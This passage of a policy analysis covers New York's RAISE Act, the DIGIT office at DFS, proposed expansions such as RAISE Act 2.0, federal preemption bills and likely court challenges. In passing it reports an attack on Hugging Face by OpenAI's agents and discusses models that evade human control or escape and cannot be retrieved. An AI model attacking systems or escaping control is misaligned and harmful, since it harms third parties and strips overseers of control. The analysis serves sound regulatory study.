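The strongest argument for DFS is that the firms it regulates now depend on the models that DIGIT will oversee. In September 2026, DFS warned banks to reconsider their cyber risks when a powerful new model comes out. To do that, a bank has to find out what the model can do, and the developer's transparency report is one of the few places it can look. DFS therefore has a practical reason to want those reports to be accurate, which an agency with no banks to protect would lack.

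DFS is also collecting information about AI agents in finance. Its request for information in early December covers agents that compare prices, make purchases and manage money for consumers, and others that banks and insurers use to give advice or serve customers, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). The questions fall into four areas:

- how people use the agents, with what benefits and risks;
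- the data behind them;
- what they can do and who controls it;
- the cybersecurity risks they create.

Asrow said gathering this information was essential to "developing clear expectations". The questions on control and cybersecurity overlap with the RAISE Act's treatment of models that act without human oversight.

Suppose a developer tells DIGIT in a quarterly summary that an internal model has become very good at breaking into payment systems. DFS would know which banks ran the vulnerable systems and could tell them to take precautions before the model's release. This would repeat the Signature phone call, with an AI developer on one side and a bank on the other. But the summaries are confidential, so DFS would need a procedure for warning banks without revealing the source.

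This interest could also distort the office's priorities. Everyday fraud by AI agents could draw attention away from rarer dangers at DFS, as chatbot complaints could at the attorney general's ASSET Unit. A department that cares about AI mainly because of banks could learn a lot about shopping agents but little about the risks the legislature wrote the Act to address.

### The case against DFS

The most obvious objection is that DFS has no known expertise in most of the Act's catastrophic risks. Its cybersecurity staff cover one of them, but nothing in its record concerns biological weapons or models that evade human control. No other state agency has all of these skills either, so New York would have had to hire or borrow experts wherever it put the office. The choice of department therefore matters less than the department's ability to recruit. But DFS has recruited badly for most of its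 history. It struggled to keep bank examiners, whose skills are more common than those needed to test a frontier model. The Binghamton research center may supply some of the missing expertise.

A second worry is the department's mission, which is mainly to keep financial firms solvent and protect their customers. An AI developer could be solvent and have satisfied customers, yet still cause a catastrophe that harms people who never dealt with it.

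Because DFS polices money laundering, it has practice in making companies watch for misuse that harms outsiders and may not hurt the company itself. White & Case reports that DFS's most serious concern about Coinbase was the exchange's program against money laundering and terrorist financing. The victims of a terrorist attack are not usually customers of the exchange that carried the money. However, federal law already specifies what financial firms must look for and when they must report it, and nobody has written comparable rules for misuse of frontier models.

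People have long feared that agencies of this kind will be captured, meaning that they come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The BitLicense is a poor example of capture. DFS made applicants wait for years, fined several of the best-known firms and in February 2023 ordered Paxos to stop issuing a virtual currency it produced for Binance. Few established licensees seem to have liked the process, though they may have gained from it because it kept rivals out, as Stigler would have predicted.

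AI developers could gain influence over DIGIT in a less visible way, because its staff will learn much of what they know about frontier models from the companies. The staff may gradually come to share the companies' view of which risks are realistic. Bank examiners can check a bank's view of its risks against decades of bank failures, but there is no comparable history for AI.

The most serious objection is that an office that receives documents may mistake good documents for safety. DFS itself accused Coinbase of treating checks on new customers as a "simple check-the-box exercise". In the Paxos case, Binance had assured Paxos that it kept American customers out, and DFS alleged that Paxos never checked this independently. An outside firm traced $1.6 billion in transactions by illicit actors through Binance's platform, while Paxos's compliance managers kept telling colleagues that Binance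 had a reasonable compliance program.

DFS penalized Paxos for accepting a large company's statements about its own controls without testing them, and DIGIT could easily end up in the same position.

John Bailey, who wrote the AEI report on state AI laws, defends mandatory disclosure, arguing that it holds developers to their safety commitments. A written commitment does give the attorney general something to enforce. But Coinbase had made commitments to DFS after its 2020 examination, and only a later investigation showed DFS that the company had not kept them. Disclosure without checking would not have revealed this. That weakness lies more in the powers the legislature gave DIGIT than in its choice of DFS.

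### Where the comparison with banking fails

A bank examiner starts with numbers that have an agreed meaning. American banks must hold common equity, roughly the owners' own money, equal to at least 4.5% of their assets after weighting each asset for risk. A bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets and only $4 billion in common equity falls short, and two examiners working separately should reach that same answer because accounting standards define what counts.

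Nothing like this exists for dangerous AI capabilities. Suppose a developer asks a model 100 questions about fixing problems in the production of a dangerous virus, and the model gets 60 right. DIGIT would have no agreed pass mark to compare that with, and the developer might have set its own threshold at 50 or 80. The score also depends on how the model is tested. The model might get 75 right if the testers let it search the internet or gave it several attempts at each question, and no accounting standard specifies which method to use. Even an accurate score would not show how much the model would help someone working in a real laboratory.

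The consequences of failure also differ. DFS could close Signature Bank on a Sunday because the FDIC was ready to take over, with a fund to pay insured depositors. No agency is ready to take over an escaped model, and seizing the developer's offices would not retrieve copies running on other people's computers.

The numbers give bank examiners only limited certainty, though. Regulators kept Signature's overall rating at 2, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), until 11 March 2023, the day before it closed, when they cut it to 5. DFS also admitted in its review that the standard assumptions about how fast depositors withdraw money had "not kept pace with customer behavior", in a passage that bankregblog quotes. Examiners had precise ratios and still misjudged how quickly a bank could fail, although the ratios did give them a clear basis for closing it once they had the figures.

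Much of DFS's supervision relies on examiners' judgment rather than numerical ratios. Firms assess their own cybersecurity and money-laundering risks, and DFS examiners check the results, because no figure determines whether a firm's safeguards are adequate. This is a much better model for AI oversight than capital rules, and DFS already has experience with it. However, the Act gives DIGIT the companies' own assessments without examiners to check them.

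DIGIT could still make the developers' numbers more useful. It could use its power to add reporting requirements to ask every large developer to describe its tests in the same way, including the tools the model had, the number of attempts and the people who did the testing. That would not create a pass mark. But if three developers reported allowing a model ten attempts at each question and a fourth reported allowing only one, DIGIT could ask the fourth why, even without a virologist on its staff.

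## Could the office's powers be widened, or overridden by federal law?

DIGIT could gain a great deal of power in 2027 or lose most of its work. In late October 2026, two New York legislators introduced a bill under which state-licensed examiners would check AI companies' safety practices and DIGIT could limit the computing power those companies use. In Congress, members of both parties have worked on bills that would replace much of the RAISE Act with federal rules. None of these bills appears to have passed by early December. President Trump has also issued an executive order against state AI laws, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law.

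### Two bills from May 2026

Senator Gounardes started trying to strengthen the RAISE Act seven weeks after Governor Hochul signed the amended version. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would require DIGIT to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by 1 July 2028 and review them every year. At present a company can write a weak framework and comply with it. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and Hochul complained about this kind of vague wording in December 2025. The bill addresses much of that complaint by requiring DIGIT to define the phrase in regulations before any company has to comply.

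The other bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would bring back a version of the yearly audit that legislators dropped in June 2025. Each large developer would hire an outside verifier to report on whether it had followed its framework, where the framework was unclear, whether its redactions were justified, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk conflicted with the verifier's findings. The verifier would see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the job. DIGIT and the attorney general could read the full report on request, and the public would get a summary.

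A developer would choose its own verifier but could not make the verifier's pay depend on the result. From 2029, developers could use only DIGIT-accredited verifiers, and DIGIT could withdraw accreditation for poor work.

### What RAISE Act 2.0 would add

Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright went much further in October with S10731, known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would apply to companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* gives the proposed fines and the interval between risk assessments.

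| Subject | RAISE Act | RAISE Act 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Test for the heavier duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | More than $1 billion spent over three years |
| Regular reports | Summaries of risk from internal use | Quarterly reports on automated AI research and computing resources |
| Reports within 72 hours | Critical safety incidents | Significant increases in risk or in research automation |
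| Risk assessments | No fixed interval | Every 90 days |
| Outside review | Companies describe any they use | State-licensed examiners |
| Limits on computing | None | DIGIT can impose them to reduce catastrophic risk |
| Court orders to stop an activity | No express power | The attorney general can seek them |
| Largest fines | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day |

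The spending test would cover companies that the current Act regulates lightly. A start-up that had spent $1.5 billion on frontier models and sold nothing would have to file the same reports as the biggest companies.

Several of the new duties concern automated AI research, in which AI models help design, program and test their successors. If models took over most of this work, a developer could make large advances between quarterly reports. DIGIT would need to define how companies measure automation, because a company where AI writes 90% of the code might still have people choose every experiment.

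The new 72-hour reports would be required even without an injury, unlike most current incident reports. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might have qualified as a significant increase in risk.

### Which changes would make DIGIT a supervisor?

The examiners would do the most to turn DIGIT from a registry into a supervisor, because they could check, before anything went wrong, how a company had tested its models. Risk assessments every 90 days would help by giving them something recent to check.

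Finding the examiners might be as hard as staffing DIGIT. The research center at Binghamton University may eventually help, because it will train researchers as well as test AI systems, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026).

Limiting a company's computing goes beyond everyday supervision, although banking offers a rough precedent. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it fixed its risk management, and it lifted the cap in 2025. The Federal Reserve could measure the bank's size from its accounts. DIGIT would need a similar way to check how much computing a company was using, much of it probably in other states. Without examiners, it would have to rely on the company's own reports to set limits.

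Court orders and daily fines would give the attorney general much stronger enforcement powers. Fines for a first violation that lasted thirty days could total $30 million, as much as the highest fine in the June 2025 bill. But these powers would not help DIGIT's staff discover a problem.

### The arguments over RAISE Act 2.0

Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that the state needs experts with the same technical background as the companies' researchers, or the companies could "run circles around them". As evidence, Snyder said outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had limited access to company information and only a few days to work. This is a good argument for examiners, because a company that invites reviewers in can decide what they see.

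Snyder argues that computing should be limited because the race between companies has outpaced the science of making models safe. Executives of several major AI companies seem to agree, and in September they called for an industrywide slowdown, Spangler reports. One state can't slow the whole industry, because a company with no link to New York could continue at full speed and overtake those that obeyed.

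Opponents do not appear to have published a detailed case against RAISE Act 2.0, but some of their older objections apply to it. The libertarian Reason Foundation objected in *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, a commentary on the original law, that the law strengthened the executive at the expense of legislative oversight. This objection is weak against an office that mostly receives documents, but much stronger against the new bill, under which appointed officials could decide that a company was using too much computing. A precise legal test for imposing a limit, with a quick appeal to a judge, would largely answer it.

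In early November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee. New York's bills lapse at the end of each two-year legislative term, so in January 2027 the sponsors will have to reintroduce it and the two bills from May. Each would then need approval from both houses and the governor.

### What the governor wants

Hochul has promised more AI regulation without publicly committing to this bill. Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, reported in late November that she planned to make the subject a main part of her annual address in January. At the time, she was signing a five-year ban on selling toys with AI chatbots.

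It is unclear how firm the governor's "kill switch" idea for AI models is. The text of Spangler's September article says the state could "investigate" such safeguards, but the summary says "require". California's governor has made similar proposals. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed that developers keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" certain AI systems.

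DIGIT probably could not impose a kill switch by rule under the present Act, so Hochul would need a new law. Its drafters would have to decide how to treat developers that give their models away, because a company can switch off the copies on its own computers but not those that others have downloaded. Requiring a switch for every copy would therefore ban such releases, while exempting downloaded copies would leave the models that are hardest to control without one.

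Hochul's record makes it hard to predict what she would sign. In December 2025 she insisted on weakening the RAISE Act. But in July 2026 she issued an executive order that halted construction of large data centers for a year, which suggests she has become more willing to restrict the industry directly.

### What President Trump's order can and cannot do

Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025, while Hochul was still negotiating over the RAISE Act. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and federal law here means the Constitution itself, treaties, statutes and the regulations that agencies write under those statutes. An executive order instructs the president's own officials. It can direct them to sue New York, but it cannot excuse OpenAI from registering with DIGIT.

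The order directed the US attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws "inconsistent" with a policy of minimal regulation. It told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that might compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. It also directed federal officials to draft legislation that would override state AI laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would do the same. Such a standard could override New York's rules only if Congress had given the commission authority over AI developers, which is doubtful because the statutes it administers deal with communications.

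As of early December 2026, the task force does not appear to have sued New York over the RAISE Act or California over the TFAIA. It may be waiting for New York's law to take effect. If it sues, it will have to prove that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, not just with the president's policy.

The federal and New York governments disagree sharply on AI policy. A White House official told Spangler that the most restrictive states "should not dictate national AI policy". Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

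### The bills in Congress

Congress, unlike the president, can override state law. In May 2025 congressional Republicans proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, responded that AI changes too quickly for anyone to declare it safe and leave it unmonitored for a decade. The Senate voted 99–1 that July to drop the proposal. The main bills since then would replace state rules with federal ones.

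Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their later FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026) is narrower. Its provisions on audits and transparency reports for frontier developers come from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (July 2026).

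LawAI, a legal research group, describes the reporting duties in the broader proposal as similar to New York's and California's. The proposal would also have CAISI, the federal government's center for AI standards and testing, set up regular independent audits. If Congress enacted both parts, the public would learn at least as much about developers as it will under the RAISE Act, and developers would face audits that New York's law doesn't require.

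DIGIT would lose most of its purpose under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would override state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The sponsor's summary names the RAISE Act, the TFAIA and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. States could still apply their general laws, regulate businesses that deploy AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI. New York's attorney general could therefore still sue a developer under general consumer or business law.

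Registration with DIGIT might survive, since it is not obviously a transparency rule, but the office could do little with the information. The federal law would probably displace RAISE Act 2.0's state-licensed examiners, because they look like third-party auditors. The Act's limits on computing fit none of the three subjects and might remain, which would leave DIGIT with a drastic power and no good way of knowing when to use it.

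The essay also points out that nothing in the FRONTIER Act ties the override to the new federal duties. If a company persuaded a court that the federal transparency rules violated free speech, the court could strike down those rules but leave the override in place, so that neither level of government could require disclosure. New York could then cite *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress may regulate companies but may not simply order states not to legislate. A much safer solution would be for Congress to add the sentence the essay recommends, which would make the override depend on the duties.

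Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger federal law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A federal power to block models would be a far stronger protection than anything DIGIT has, so New Yorkers could be safer under this law even if it made DIGIT redundant, provided federal officials were willing to use the power.

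In a September letter to Senate leaders, the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations (ARI, 2026) opposed giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". They asked Congress to set binding minimum standards and let states go beyond them. The RAISE Act would then stay in force, and New York could still pass RAISE Act 2.0.

### After the November elections

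Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by then will lapse, including H.R. 9925. According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), some Democrats feared in October that Republicans would push a bill through between the election and the handover. The candidates it named included the FRONTIER Act and a reported bill from Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, though the second then seemed far from a deal.

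The new majority is more interested in regulating AI than in leaving it alone, as the headline of Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests. Congress is therefore unlikely to override state laws without putting federal rules in their place. But Democrats have helped to write bills that override state laws, and Trump can block any bill that lacks two-thirds support in both houses. A likely bargain would give Democrats stronger federal duties and Trump a single national standard. DIGIT's future may depend on how many of its tasks the negotiators think duplicate federal work.

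### Challenges in court

A developer or trade group could challenge the RAISE Act in court without waiting for Congress. One probable argument is that the act burdens interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts have inferred that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden their trade far more than the local benefit justifies.

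New York's best precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and refused to treat a state law as invalid merely because most of its effects fall elsewhere. New York can also argue that it makes the same demands of in-state and out-of-state developers, and that companies already prepare similar documents for California.

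The Act's exemption for universities is vulnerable to legal challenge because it covers only those in New York, and so discriminates on its face against universities in other states. The state could answer that universities do not compete with companies like OpenAI. If a court disagreed, it could strike out the exemption or extend it to universities elsewhere, and keep the rest of the Act.

Limits on computing would be much harder to defend. If DIGIT told a Californian company to slow a training run in Texas, it would be directly controlling conduct outside New York, whereas California's pork rule applied to sales inside California. New York would have to argue that the model's later use in the state, or the danger to people there, was a sufficient connection. An order that only restricted the model's deployment in New York would be easier to defend.

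The other probable argument concerns free speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually accept rules that make businesses disclose plain facts about their products. In 2009, the federal appeals court covering New York upheld New York City's requirement that chain restaurants print calorie counts on their menus.

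Writing a safety framework takes more judgment than posting a calorie count, because a company has to explain which capabilities it considers dangerous and why its safeguards are adequate. A developer could cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made online businesses report on the risk of children seeing harmful material. The court objected that the rule required companies to give opinions on controversial speech. That court covers the western states, so its decision does not bind judges in New York.

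New York could reply that the RAISE Act concerns deaths and large-scale damage rather than offensive content, and that each company decides what its framework contains. This reply is fairly strong, but the published frameworks are the part of the Act most vulnerable to this challenge. Incident reports are easier to defend because companies send them to a regulator in confidence and they consist mainly of facts, much like the reports banks already file with DFS.

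### Accepting a federal standard by choice

The RAISE Act itself lets federal rules take over some of DIGIT's work in a milder way, by allowing developers to report incidents under an equivalent federal standard and send DIGIT copies. DIGIT can revoke its approval of a standard, according to PRIA's *Relates to transparency and safety requirements for developers of artificial intelligence models*.

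If a federal agency required developers to report the same kinds of incident within 72 hours, DIGIT could accept that standard, and a company would write one report for both governments. If the agency later extended the deadline to thirty days, DIGIT could withdraw its approval, and the company would have to meet New York's deadline again. Under the FRONTIER Act's override, DIGIT would have no say and no right under the RAISE Act to a copy of the report.

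The clause covers only incident reports, so a developer's other duties to New York would remain. DIGIT does not appear to have approved any federal standard yet. Once it does, developers will find it harder to argue in court that New York makes them report the same incidents twice.
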